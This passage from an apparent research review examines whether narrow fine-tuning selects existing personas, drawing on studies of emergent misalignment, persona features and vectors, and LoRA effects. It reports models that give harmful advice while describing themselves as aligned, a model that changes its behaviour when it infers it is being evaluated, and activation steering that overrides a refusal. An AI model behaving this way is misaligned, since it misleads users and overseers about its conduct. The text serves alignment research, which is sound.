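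An AI agent with access to these clues was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. The implanted facts therefore do not behave quite like ordinary knowledge, since knowledge about ovens should not affect how a model processes an unrelated web page. Fine-tuning seems to have given these models a slight bias toward the topic as well as knowledge of it, although ordinary prompts did not make this obvious.

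The researchers suspect overfitting, because every training document is about the same subject. Mixing in ordinary pre-training text removed most of the bias, but in some cases the model then learned the intended content less well. An experiment on implanted beliefs should therefore include a control model trained on true documents about the same subject. Otherwise, a change in behaviour might come from this bias rather than from the false claim.

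If a model holds such a belief deeply, the belief should affect its reasoning on related questions and survive a challenge. Marks and colleagues describe a case that goes some way beyond repeating a claim, in which Hua and colleagues (2025) trained Llama Nemotron on documents saying that it adds type hints (optional labels in Python code) only when someone is evaluating it. The model then added them when a prompt said it was being evaluated, and also when it could infer this without being told. But nothing in pre-training contradicts a claim about one model's coding habits, so this result is weak evidence that training could instil a false claim about baking, which thousands of real recipes contradict.

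Training on documents that contain a false claim might teach a model only that the Assistant believes it, just as a base model can write a convincing flat-earther without treating the earth as flat in its other texts. The training might instead change what every character takes for granted. An experimenter could test this by asking the fine-tuned model for a chemistry lecture, a grandmother's recipe and an argument between two bakers. The claim belongs to a persona if it appears only in the Assistant's answers, and to the model's shared knowledge if it appears everywhere. The activation differences on ordinary web text are slight evidence of a shared change, because that text contains no assistant, but they show the subject of the training more clearly than they show any belief.

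### Whether skills carry over between dispositions

The four-way comparison assumes that different characters can use the same knowledge. A 2026 experiment tested this by training models on two tasks at once, with a different disposition for each. For example, a model might learn to answer one task in bold type and the other in plain type. The experiment then checked whether the model could still do each task when told to use the other style.

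The experiment used three tasks that the models could barely do beforehand, if at all. The first was solving chess puzzles, and the second was answering questions about events in 2024, many of which were too recent to be in the models' pre-training data. In the third, the model had to look up two numbers in a table, subtract one from the other and use the result to find a colour in a second table. The instructions left out the subtraction, so the model had to learn it from the examples. Besides bold and plain type, the dispositions included hedged and confident answers, and answers with and without step-by-step reasoning.

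On the table task and the questions about events, skills carried over almost completely between bold and plain type and between hedged and confident answers. But a model that had learned the recent facts while reasoning step by step had growing difficulty answering without the reasoning, although recalling a fact shouldn't require it. The model may have come to depend on the extra text to retrieve the answer. If so, its difficulty came from a change in how it computed the answer and had little to do with character.

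Chess skill carried over much less well, even between bold and plain type, a difference irrelevant to chess. For the first 5,000 training steps, the model improved in both styles, though more slowly in the one it had not practised. After that, it kept improving in the practised style and got worse in the other. This may be because chess is difficult, but chess answers were also longer, and the tasks differed in other ways.

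As training went on, the models also followed the instruction to switch styles less often, and sometimes not at all. The researcher left out results once fewer than half the answers followed the instruction, which removed nearly all the chess results for step-by-step reasoning. All the training was supervised, so the experiment doesn't show whether skills learned through reinforcement learning would carry over better.

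If the chess result holds more generally, a persona prompt could make a fine-tuned model look less knowledgeable than it is. A model that learned chess as a confident assistant might play worse as a hesitant one, even though its training is the same. Experimenters comparing personas would therefore need to test each skill in the style the model learned it in before concluding that the knowledge was missing.

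## Trait combinations in narrowly fine-tuned models

Marks and colleagues suggest that emergent misalignment comes from selecting a malicious character that the base model could already write. If so, the fine-tuned model should show all of that character's traits. A model that gives reckless financial advice because it is playing a villain should also give harmful health advice and describe itself as a villain would. A fine-tuned model whose combination of traits matches no mixture of prompted characters would be outside the hull.

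### Evidence for a villain learned in pre-training

Much of the evidence that a villain persona exists before fine-tuning comes from models' internal activations. Few of the numbers in these activations mean anything individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call each direction a feature and label it by reading the texts in which it is most active. Wang and colleagues obtained 2.1 million features by training a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for pre-training text.

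They then compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, using 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers. They took the thousand features whose activity had risen most, added each one to the original model's activations, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was the one active on quotations from immoral characters. The rise in this feature alone separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the comparison. The feature also responded to jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona. Several of the other nine concerned sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

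The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was malicious. Misaligned answers appeared only at higher proportions, 75 per cent for insecure code and 25 per cent for health advice. This fits slightly poorly with a mixture of personas. If the model picked a villain for a few answers and an ordinary assistant for the rest, the feature should become more active only when some answers are misaligned. But the feature might track the probability of a villain before the model picks a persona, and a grader with a strict definition of misalignment could miss mild cases.

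Chen and colleagues instead computed persona vectors from prompts, recording a model's activations as it followed opposing instructions, such as to be evil or to be kind. Moskvoretskii and colleagues adapted the method, combining each of twenty questions with five wordings of each instruction and using a judge to discard answers that were incoherent or didn't show the intended trait. Although the vectors come only from prompted behaviour, training on harmful data also moves models along them. In OLMo-3, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that preference training weakened evil and sycophancy more than any other stage did. Vectors from early in training still worked afterwards, so preference training seems to weaken such characters without removing them.

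Prompted roles also carry over between subjects. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes conversations in which Qwen 3 32B played a role while answering an innocent question and was then asked a harmful one. It gave harmful answers more often after playing a demon than after playing an angel, although both roles had moved its activations about equally far from the normal assistant's.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared training on an evil character's answers to questions about health, careers and car maintenance with training on answers that were merely incorrect. Two open models trained on the evil answers became broadly malicious but kept their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The same models trained on incorrect answers showed almost no malice and lost some accuracy. However, similar incorrect advice misaligned GPT-4o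 in experiments by Wang and colleagues, so models differ in how they generalize from it.

#### Steering single features in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search for persona features in four open models. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and compared it with a copy trained on good answers. They strengthened single features in aligned models, excluding any setting that made more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent. They also tried to reverse the misalignment in the harmfully trained models by strengthening features that the training had suppressed. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, including the result of one of the most effective reversals for the medical models where the paper reports a figure.

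| Starting model | After harmful medical training | Aligned model, best single feature strengthened | Medical model, suppressed feature strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0 | 62.1 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5 | 35.0 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9 | 24.6 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7 | 16.3 | 2.5 |

In three of the four models, a single feature that existed before the harmful training produced more misalignment than the training itself. Features chosen at random from those that had shifted most produced almost none, averaging at most 0.2 per cent in the three models tested. The interventions that reduced misalignment worked through features for claims to be an assistant, safety warnings and polite expressions of uncertainty, as one would expect if the assistant and villain personas compete.

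The models seem to have more than one misaligned persona, though. Gemma 2's three strongest features produced, respectively, speeches about world domination, rigid rules about gender, and rallying cries. In Gemma 2 and Qwen, weakening the feature that best induced misalignment did not reliably remove the misalignment across subjects. A feature can therefore produce a misaligned persona without being the one that fine-tuning used.

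To find out where the features came from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that activated them most. Many were about fictional villains, domination and manipulation, often from blogs and fan sites. Fine-tuning on tidied versions of these documents did not produce coherent misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6 per cent, in a model that was incoherent a third of the time. Training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents raised the rate to 10.4 per cent in Gemma 3, with less incoherence. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role. The strict view offers a similar explanation, because a villainous answer to a user is evidence that the writer is a villain, which a fan page about a villain is not.

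These methods are better at finding old personas than new ones. As Vetter and colleagues acknowledge, a dictionary of features learned before the harmful training can show which of those features became stronger, but not which new ones the training created. Strengthening a feature also doesn't show that a prompt could have the same effect. But a model may be able to play a persona even when a prompt fails to produce it. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), for example, Gemma 3 27B refuses a prompt to take on a sadistic persona, but plays it enthusiastically when the same prompt is combined with a small addition to the model's activations.

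### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

If fine-tuning selects a candid villain persona, a model that behaves badly should also admit to being bad. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.90 between stated harmful intentions and actual harmfulness across 15 models, which fits this prediction. But self-ratings varied widely with the training data. On a scale where 1 is fully misaligned, models trained on false trivia rated themselves 0.90, while those trained on insecure code rated themselves 0.39. The original models averaged 0.04.

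Weckauff and colleagues examined this difference by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six harmful datasets. They asked each model 350 questions about subjects such as stereotypes and dangerous activities, and counted a question as harmful if the worst of ten answers scored above 3 on a five-point scale. They also asked each model whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one, and later repeated this second test with Llama 3.1 70B. All figures are percentages, and the ranges cover the first three Qwen models.

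| Training data | Qwen, worst of ten answers harmful | Qwen, chose misaligned description | Llama, chose misaligned description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 87–93 | 96–100 | 95 |
| Extreme sports advice | 87–93 | 96–100 | 81 |
| Bad medical advice | 87–93 | 96–100 | 76 |
| Insecure code | 65 | 0 | 1 |
| Bad security advice | 97 | 0 | 10 |
| Bad legal advice | 92 | 0 | 14 |

Weckauff and colleagues call the first three models coherent personas, because their self-descriptions match their behaviour, and the last three inverted personas. A further test split the models the same way. It showed each Qwen model one of its own answers beside an alternative of opposite harmfulness and asked which it would be more likely to write. When its own answer was very harmful, the financial model picked it 99 per cent of the time and the insecure-code model 14 per cent of the time. The insecure-code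 model picked its own harmless answers 97 per cent of the time. It need not be recognising its own answers, since a model that always picked the less harmful answer would score much the same.

#### Testing the inverted models against the hull

The inverted models look like the earlier hypothetical model that gives harmful advice and calls itself safe, which no fixed mixture of a saint and a candid villain could match. The figures are harder to interpret, because neither is a simple average. If ten answers to each question are independent and the worst of them is harmful for 65 per cent of questions, single answers must be harmful at least 10 per cent of the time. For the security model, where the worst answer is harmful for 97 per cent of questions, the minimum is about 30 per cent.

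The other figure can miss a rare villain because Weckauff and colleagues presented each of 150 pairs of descriptions ten times and counted only the majority choice. A villain with a weight of 10 per cent would win six or more of the ten choices in about one pair in 7,000. A mixture of 90 per cent saint and 10 per cent candid villain would therefore produce both of the insecure-code model's figures. The security model is harder to explain this way. With a weight of at least 30 per cent, the villain should have won about seven of the 150 pairs, but it won none.

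Even the security model could be a mixture if the mixture weights vary by question, with the villain persona giving advice and the saint persona describing itself. Measuring both traits in one conversation would rule this out, but in these tests the model chose between the descriptions without first giving any advice.

A defender of persona selection can also reply that hypocrites are familiar characters. Novels and newspapers contain many swindlers who insist they are honest, and a base model can surely write one. A hypocrite would choose the flattering description and disown harmful answers, as the inverted models did. So would a careless professional who sincerely believes the advice is good. The results therefore count against the idea that all narrow harmful training selects the same openly villainous persona, but not against selection from a wider range of personas.

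This reply has little value unless it predicts which datasets produce hypocrites. Weckauff and colleagues leave open what distinguishes the two groups of datasets, but subtlety is a plausible candidate. The insecure code contains no warning of its flaws. The legal and security advice comes from the same collection that Vetter and colleagues used, whose creators had removed overtly harmful answers. The financial, sports and medical advice came from another collection and was more openly reckless. Answers that conceal harm are better evidence that their writer is a deceiver than that their writer is a braggart. The subtle collection also includes medical advice, which makes this explanation easy to test. If subtlety matters, a model trained on that medical advice should describe itself as aligned.

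Prompting the original Qwen to be a hypocrite and asking it the same questions would help even more, but Weckauff and colleagues did not do this. If the prompted model reproduced the security model's harmfulness, self-description and disowning of bad answers, the combination would be inside the hull. The case for something new would be much stronger if a long search found no prompt that reproduced all three.

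Other results suggest that these traits can vary independently. In every fine-tuned Qwen model, the activation direction that distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones was nearly perpendicular to the direction for rating oneself as misaligned. This was also true of the coherent models, so it cannot explain why only some models are inverted. But it means that training could change one trait without changing the other, even if no character in the pre-training data has the resulting combination.

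Wang and colleagues found similar variety within harmful behaviour. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Models trained on subtly wrong advice recommended fewer illegal acts than those trained on obviously wrong advice. Strengthening any single feature produced a profile of misbehaviour that matched none of these models. A mixture of several personas might still match them, and so might a single persona that combines several features in every answer. Researchers cannot tell these two apart from average profiles, so they would need to check which kinds of misbehaviour occur together in the same answer.

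### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that fine-tuned models are more harmful on some questions than on others, whereas a general villain should be harmful on all of them. These differences can be predicted before training. The researchers collected 822 real user prompts that a model instructed to be evil had answered harmfully, so each prompt left room for a harmful answer. For each one, they measured how far the starting model's activations were from its average activations on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, models gave less harmful answers to prompts that were further from the training data.

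Li and colleagues measured the relationship between harmfulness and distance with a rank correlation, which is −1 if harmfulness always falls as distance increases and 0 if there is no trend. The average over twelve combinations of model and dataset was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before the harmful training. These figures somewhat overstate how predictable a single answer is, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to twenty and reported the network layer that gave the best result. However, the trend was present across many layers.

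The format of the training data mattered as well as its subject. Training on a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also causes some misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote the answers in this dataset as Python functions that return the same sentences, and did something similar with bad medical advice. They also turned insecure code into advice. Averaged over the comparisons, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment as the advice versions. If the training data mattered only as evidence of what sort of person the Assistant is, the same opinions should have had nearly the same effect in either format.

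To compare fine-tuning with prompting, Li and colleagues took four models trained on insecure code and tested them on a broader set of 2,000 prompts. They then gave the original models either an instruction to be evil or eight examples of evil answers. The table shows the correlation between harmfulness and distance from the insecure-code data.

| Starting model | Fine-tuned | Told to be evil | Eight evil examples |
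|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |
| Average harmfulness (0–100) | 28 | 50 | 17 |

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from adopting a persona. The fine-tuned models don't behave like the same models told to be evil in general, but the averages make the difference look clearer than it is. The instruction's average correlation is close to zero only because Olmo and Gemma show strong trends in opposite directions. Olmo's behavior correlates with distance as strongly when prompted as when fine-tuned. The eight examples were answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code, so measuring distance from those questions would be fairer. A prompted model might then show the same decline.

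The result rules out a villain with the same weight on every question, but not a mixture whose weights depend on the question, or a character who is malicious mainly when giving technical help. A prompt describing such a character would be a suitable comparison. Dubiński and colleagues' finding that some models misbehave only when a question resembles their training prompts also fits these explanations. But each time a defender of the theory adds a villain with a narrower range, the theory predicts less about how training on one subject will affect another.

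Li and colleagues also found that models trained on different data can become harmful through different internal changes. In Olmo, the misalignment directions from medical and financial training had a cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for those from medical training and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised them to 15.3 per cent, which would not happen if both models shared a single villain persona.

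### The same data with different training methods

Training method can decide whether a model uses a persona at all. Ordinary full fine-tuning may change every number in a network. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method that restricts the change to each weight matrix W:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, full fine-tuning can adjust about 26 million numbers. In LoRA, B has 5,120 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 5,120 columns, where r is called the rank. This leaves only 10,240 numbers to train at rank 1 and about 330,000 at rank 32. A rank-1 change can also push the matrix's output only along one fixed line, with the input determining the size and sign of the push. If the model already has a direction for malicious characters, pushing along it may be the most useful thing such a small change can do.

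Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the original 6,000 insecure-code examples with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They asked the eight standard questions, none of which mentions code, and sampled at temperature 1. Starting from the instruction-tuned model, LoRA at rank 32 made 3.4 per cent of answers misaligned, and full fine-tuning 0.3 per cent. Starting from the base model, the figures were 1.8 and 0.1 per cent. The difference held over four repetitions, and changing the learning rate or training for longer did not make full fine-tuning produce the effect.

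They also measured whether training had moved the model's activations along a persona vector for misalignment, labeled "persona direction" in the table. The table combines their figures for the instruction-tuned model, with one run at each rank.

| Training on insecure code | Misaligned answers (%) | Cosine with persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4 | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4 | – |
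| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1 | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3 | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3 | −0.10 |

Models trained at higher ranks answered in code more often, which could have hidden their misalignment, but the misalignment rate among coherent prose answers also fell, from 15.8 per cent at rank 1 to 3.1 per cent at rank 64. Full fine-tuning moved the model slightly away from the persona with both insecure and secure code, so the vulnerabilities did not cause that shift. LoRA moved the model towards the persona only with insecure code.

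Drake and Eberstadt attribute the difference to a shortcut. Before training, pushing the model towards the persona made insecure code easier to predict, so a small adapter can easily lower its loss by doing the same. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the coding habit directly, after which moving along the persona direction hardly changes the loss. Checkpoints from the full fine-tune support this explanation. The model learned to write insecure code early, and its share of misaligned answers never exceeded 0.75 per cent, so it does not seem to have adopted the persona and dropped it later.

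This is difficult to explain under the strict view. In the Bayesian update, each persona's new weight depends only on its old weight and on how well it predicted the training answers, not on the rank of a matrix. Both methods started from the same model and used the same examples, so they should have arrived at the same personas. Whether a persona is used therefore depends on the training method as well as on the evidence in the data.

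One could answer that Bayes' rule describes ideal training, which real methods approximate with varying accuracy. The ideal result might then be a narrow character who writes careless code but is otherwise harmless, and LoRA might produce a cruder one because it can't represent the difference. This answer keeps Bayes' rule, but predicting what a fine-tuned model will do would require knowing which characters a given method can easily produce. The method also affects how to interpret the evidence for personas, since both Weckauff and colleagues and Vetter and colleagues used LoRA at rank 32, and their models may rely on existing personas more than fully fine-tuned ones would.

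The pattern depends on the data and the model. Full fine-tuning of the same 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice made about 22 per cent of its answers misaligned. Risky financial advice gave 14 per cent and extreme sports advice 6 per cent, although judges rated the sports advice the most openly harmful. On insecure code, Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters stayed at or below about 2 per cent at every rank. GPT-4o became misaligned when Wang and colleagues fully fine-tuned it on insecure code, although the same combination had no effect on Qwen. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that writing insecure code is closer to general misalignment in GPT-4o's internal representations. They can't measure this closeness and infer it from the result it is meant to explain, so it is a weak explanation.

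Training conditions can change the outcome even when the data, the model and the number of trainable weights stay the same. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice while subtracting the persona direction from its activations. Misaligned answers rose from 24 to 50 per cent, whereas subtracting random directions of the same size gave between 15 and 20 per cent. They attribute the rise to training having to push harder towards the persona to overcome the subtraction. Chen and colleagues had found that, conversely, adding a persona vector during training makes a model less likely to acquire the trait, because the weights no longer have to supply it.

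## Changes to the model's whole range of personas

The strict view predicts that fine-tuning will hardly affect how a model plays a role that a prompt describes clearly, because the prompt shifts the personas' weights again. Suppose a prompt describes a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. If only one persona fits, it gets nearly all the weight both before and after fine-tuning. The strict view treats that persona's behaviour as fixed, so its answers should stay the same. The answers could still change in two cases. The description may fit several guides, some harsher than others, and training may have shifted weight among them. Or training may have made an unrelated persona so probable that the prompt can't outweigh it.

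### Role-play after training on insecure code

Costa and Vicente tested how models play other characters after training on insecure code. They used the same four starting models and secure-code controls as in their alignment tests, and gave each model 100 personas to play, including the tour guide. Each persona used a scale from 0 to 5 to rate 30 items from a questionnaire about moral values. For one item, the persona rated how far it agreed that all children need to learn respect for authority. Each model answered every item ten times per persona, giving about 30,000 ratings per model.

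After training on insecure code, all four models chose 0 and 5 more often and several middle ratings less often. The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with a personality questionnaire that uses a scale from 1 to 5.

| GPT-4o | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral questionnaire, ratings at the ends of the scale | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Personality questionnaire, ratings at the ends of the scale | 30% | 27% | 60% |
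| Moral questionnaire, cases (of 3,000) where repeated ratings differed by 4 or more points | 0 | 2 | 109 |

Fine-tuning on secure code alone produced more than half of the rise in extreme ratings on the moral questionnaire but none of the rise on the personality questionnaire, so the vulnerabilities are a better explanation for the personality results.

Costa and Vicente also compared the full distributions of ratings using the KL divergence. The average divergence from the starting models was 2.03 bits for the insecure-code models and 0.57 bits for the secure-code models. This means that ratings typical of the starting models became about four times less probable after insecure code and about one and a half times less probable after secure code. The starting models differed from one another by 0.19 bits on average, or about 0.25 bits excluding the zeros from comparing each model with itself.

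Repeated answers also became less consistent. Consistency was measured as one divided by the average standard deviation of the ten ratings. It fell by an average of 75 per cent after fine-tuning on insecure code and 60 per cent after fine-tuning on secure code, so much of the fall occurred with either kind of code. The percentages understate the difference between the two, because a 60 per cent fall means the standard deviation rose to 2.5 times its original value, and a 75 per cent fall means it rose to four times. When ratings varied after secure code, they usually did so by a single point, while gaps of two or more points were much more common after insecure code.

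The sampling temperature of 0.1 greatly exaggerates small differences in probability. A model that gives a rating of 4 a probability of 52 per cent and a rating of 5 a probability of 48 per cent will answer 5 about 31 per cent of the time at that temperature. If fine-tuning swaps the two probabilities, the figure rises to 69 per cent. Some of the shift towards extreme ratings may therefore reflect small changes in the underlying probabilities.

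None of the four models showed a detectable loss of accuracy on 228 questions from MMLU, so they had not simply become less capable. Costa and Vicente also asked all three versions of GPT-4o to look up numbers in small tables and reply in the questionnaire's answer format, and each version got all 300 answers right. However, these checks didn't involve playing a character. The Qwen models also got worse in other ways. On open-ended questions, Qwen3-235B's coherence fell from 99 out of 100 to 46 after fine-tuning on secure code and to 51 after fine-tuning on insecure code.

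Other harmful data had similar but smaller effects. Fine-tuning two Qwen models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports advice reduced consistency by 38 to 47 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for good medical advice. A fifth starting model, DeepSeek-V3.1, lost about 35 per cent of its consistency after fine-tuning on either kind of code. The researchers excluded it from the main analysis because both fine-tuned versions answered most of the open-ended questions with code.

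Costa and Vicente call the overall effect persona-model collapse, meaning that the model gets worse at representing characters and keeping them distinct. The term is slightly misleading, since the characters did not all become alike. They became cruder and less stable, and the differences between their average ratings grew by 70 per cent after fine-tuning on insecure code.

### A poorer set of personas

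Despite these results, the models could still be inside the convex hull of their original behaviour. Suppose the tour-guide prompt allows two personas, a moderate guide who gives extreme ratings 10 per cent of the time and a dogmatic one who gives them 90 per cent of the time. If the dogmatic guide has a weight of 11 per cent, the overall rate is 19 per cent, as it was for GPT-4o before fine-tuning. Raising that weight to 79 per cent brings the overall rate to 73 per cent. A mixture could also explain the loss of consistency, because a model that switches between the two guides from one answer to the next will vary more than either guide does.

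The original GPT-4o could presumably play dogmatic versions of many of the 100 personas if a prompt asked for them. If such prompts matched all the new answers, the fine-tuned model would have a poorer set of personas that still lay inside the original hull. Nobody has tried this, and the test would need to use temperature 1. Even if the prompts did match the answers, the strict view would allow the result but not predict it, because it doesn't explain why training on code, especially secure code, should favour dogmatic tour guides.

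Costa and Vicente tried eight openly toxic personas, such as a vengeful prison guard and a corrupt gang enforcer. When three of the starting models played these characters, they gave low ratings to care and fairness. The insecure-code models, asked the same questions without a role, kept their high ratings for care and fairness and in most cases raised their ratings for loyalty, authority and purity. So these models were not answering as any of the eight villains. But a strict, kindly priest or someone who agrees with almost everything might also rate all five values highly. Prompts for those characters would be a better test of whether the profile is new.

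### The shape of persona space

A model's internal activations offer another way to look for changes to its personas. Costa and Vicente gave the three versions of Qwen3-235B 1,000 persona descriptions and recorded the activations at the end of each prompt. This produced a cloud of 1,000 points at each layer. They measured how many dimensions the cloud effectively occupies with the participation ratio:

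PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃² + …)

Here λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the cloud along its main directions, which are perpendicular. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. If three directions have variances of 8, 1 and 1, the ratio is about 1.5, because 80% of the variance lies along the first direction.

At the final layer, the ratio fell 10.5 per cent after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. In most other layers the effect was small and uneven, and the average difference between the two kinds of training was only half a percentage point. Each kind of training was run only once, so the difference might not recur.

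The participation ratio does not change if every persona moves by the same amount in the same direction, or if the whole cloud shrinks evenly. Costa and Vicente therefore treat its fall as evidence against a uniform shift towards a villain. But a change in weights need not be uniform. If training pulls every persona 20 per cent of the way towards one villain, the cloud shrinks evenly and the ratio stays the same. If it pulls some personas 10 per cent of the way and others 30 per cent, they spread out along the line to the villain, and the ratio can fall. The measurement therefore can't distinguish a change in the personas themselves from a change only in the relations among them.

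A 2026 forum study instead found an increase in the number of dimensions. It compared persona vectors for 48 to 200 roles before and after narrow fine-tuning, in models from several families. The participation ratio rose in every fine-tuned model, including controls that did not become misaligned. The two studies used different models and measured different things. The forum study averaged activations over answers written in character, mostly at a layer about 70 per cent of the way through the network, whereas Costa and Vicente used activations from the end of the prompt and found their clearest effect in the last layers. Until someone applies both methods to the same models, neither result is good evidence that harmful training generally shrinks or expands persona space.

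Most of the movement in the forum study was a single shift shared by all the roles. This shift also appeared in the aligned control, so it seems to be a general effect of narrow fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt similarly found that secure and insecure code had about the same effect on movement along a general alignment direction.

The forum study distinguishes two ways that fine-tuning could cause misalignment. It could make every role behave worse, which in the mixture notation would change the personas' own distributions, the pₖ, or it could make a bad role appear in a wider range of situations, which would change the personas' weights. The shared shift looks like the first kind of change. The Assistant also tended to move further than the other roles, and within each family it moved furthest in the most misaligned models. This is some evidence for the second kind, but with three to five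 fine-tuned models per family it is only suggestive. Subtracting the shared shift reduced misalignment in the Qwen models but did not in the Llama models.

### Blocking the existing persona directions

If harmful training built an entirely new character, blocking the model's existing persona directions should not prevent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful training, Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. The resulting directions overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects.

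Nadaf then fine-tuned the model while removing these directions from its activations at every step. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. When Nadaf added the directions to the original model, without any harmful training, up to 45.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned. This is good evidence that broad misalignment in this model depends on something that existed before the harmful training. However, removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so it may have blocked learning more generally. The starting model was also already instruction-tuned, so the directions may not have come from pre-training.

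The result seems to conflict with Drake and Eberstadt's finding that subtracting a persona direction during training made a smaller Qwen model more misaligned. This may be because the interventions differ. Training can overcome a fixed subtraction by pushing the model further along the direction, but that has no effect if the whole component is removed each time.

### A coin flip outside the Assistant's turn

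Fine-tuning can also affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing, such as a user's message. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between two tasks. The tasks were working out the probability of rolling a total of seven with two dice, for heads, and writing a program to calculate how to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible, for tails. The message stopped just before the result. The model assigned a probability of 88 per cent to "heads" as the next word and 1 per cent to "tails".

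The researchers tried 50 versions of the message, pairing each of five tasks Claude prefers with each of five it disfavours and swapping which task went with heads. The fine-tuned model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task. Its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50 per cent.

If every persona in the base model expects a fair coin, reweighting the personas can't produce this bias, because averaging their predictions still gives even odds. But the base model can surely write text in which coins are not fair. It might predict the harmless task if prompted with a fable where luck always favours the innocent, or with a transcript of ten earlier flips that all led to the harmless task. Marks and colleagues don't report trying such prompts. Their experiment shows that fine-tuning changed the model's default prediction, but it doesn't rule out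 that a prompt could have produced the same prediction before fine-tuning.

Marks and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that the language model itself has acquired preferences like the Assistant's and acts on them whoever is speaking. They call this the shoggoth view, after a fictional monster that people use to represent an alien mind behind a friendly mask. The second is that the model has learned to predict stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. The third, which they call persona leakage, is that fine-tuning has strengthened the Assistant's traits in everything the model writes, or perhaps in all its personas.

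Only the second explanation fits easily with the strict view, since a base model can already generate stories of that kind and training could raise their weight. Leakage into other personas would mean training had changed the pₖ themselves. A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues preferred a similar explanation, in which an "authorial voice" affects other characters as well as the Assistant.

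*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) repeated the test on models fine-tuned to give harmful answers in narrow areas. The users' messages in the training data were ordinary and harmless, and the training applied only to the Assistant's replies. Even so, the bias towards the harmless task shrank, and in some cases the models favoured the harmful one. The bias is therefore unlikely to come from what a model learns about users. The Assistant's own preferences, measured separately, predicted which tasks would bias the coin most. That fits leakage, but it also fits the Assistant steering the coin towards the tasks it prefers.

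The Assistant's own choices show a similar bias. In *Value Leakage* (2026), GPT-5.5 was supposed to choose activities at random and ignore its preferences, but it still favoured the activities it preferred. The correlation between preference and choice was 0.14 when the model could call a function that returned a fair coin flip, and 0.53 when it could only look up the current time. In the second case, the bias often arose because the model decided how to convert the time into a choice after seeing the time. This bias requires no leakage, since the Assistant itself is making the choices.

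There is some evidence against strong leakage. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes classifiers trained to predict one persona's preferences from a model's activations and then applied to a different persona. If every persona had the Assistant's preferences underneath its own, the classifiers' errors should have leaned mainly towards the Assistant. They leaned about twice as strongly towards the persona used for training as towards the Assistant. The lean towards the Assistant may be because its preferences are close to the average of the other personas' preferences.

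Fine-tuned models still seem to do ordinary prediction on most text outside a chat. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file. Extremely harmful text is an exception. When given the opening of a document on how to make anthrax, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject.

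### A router that switches personas

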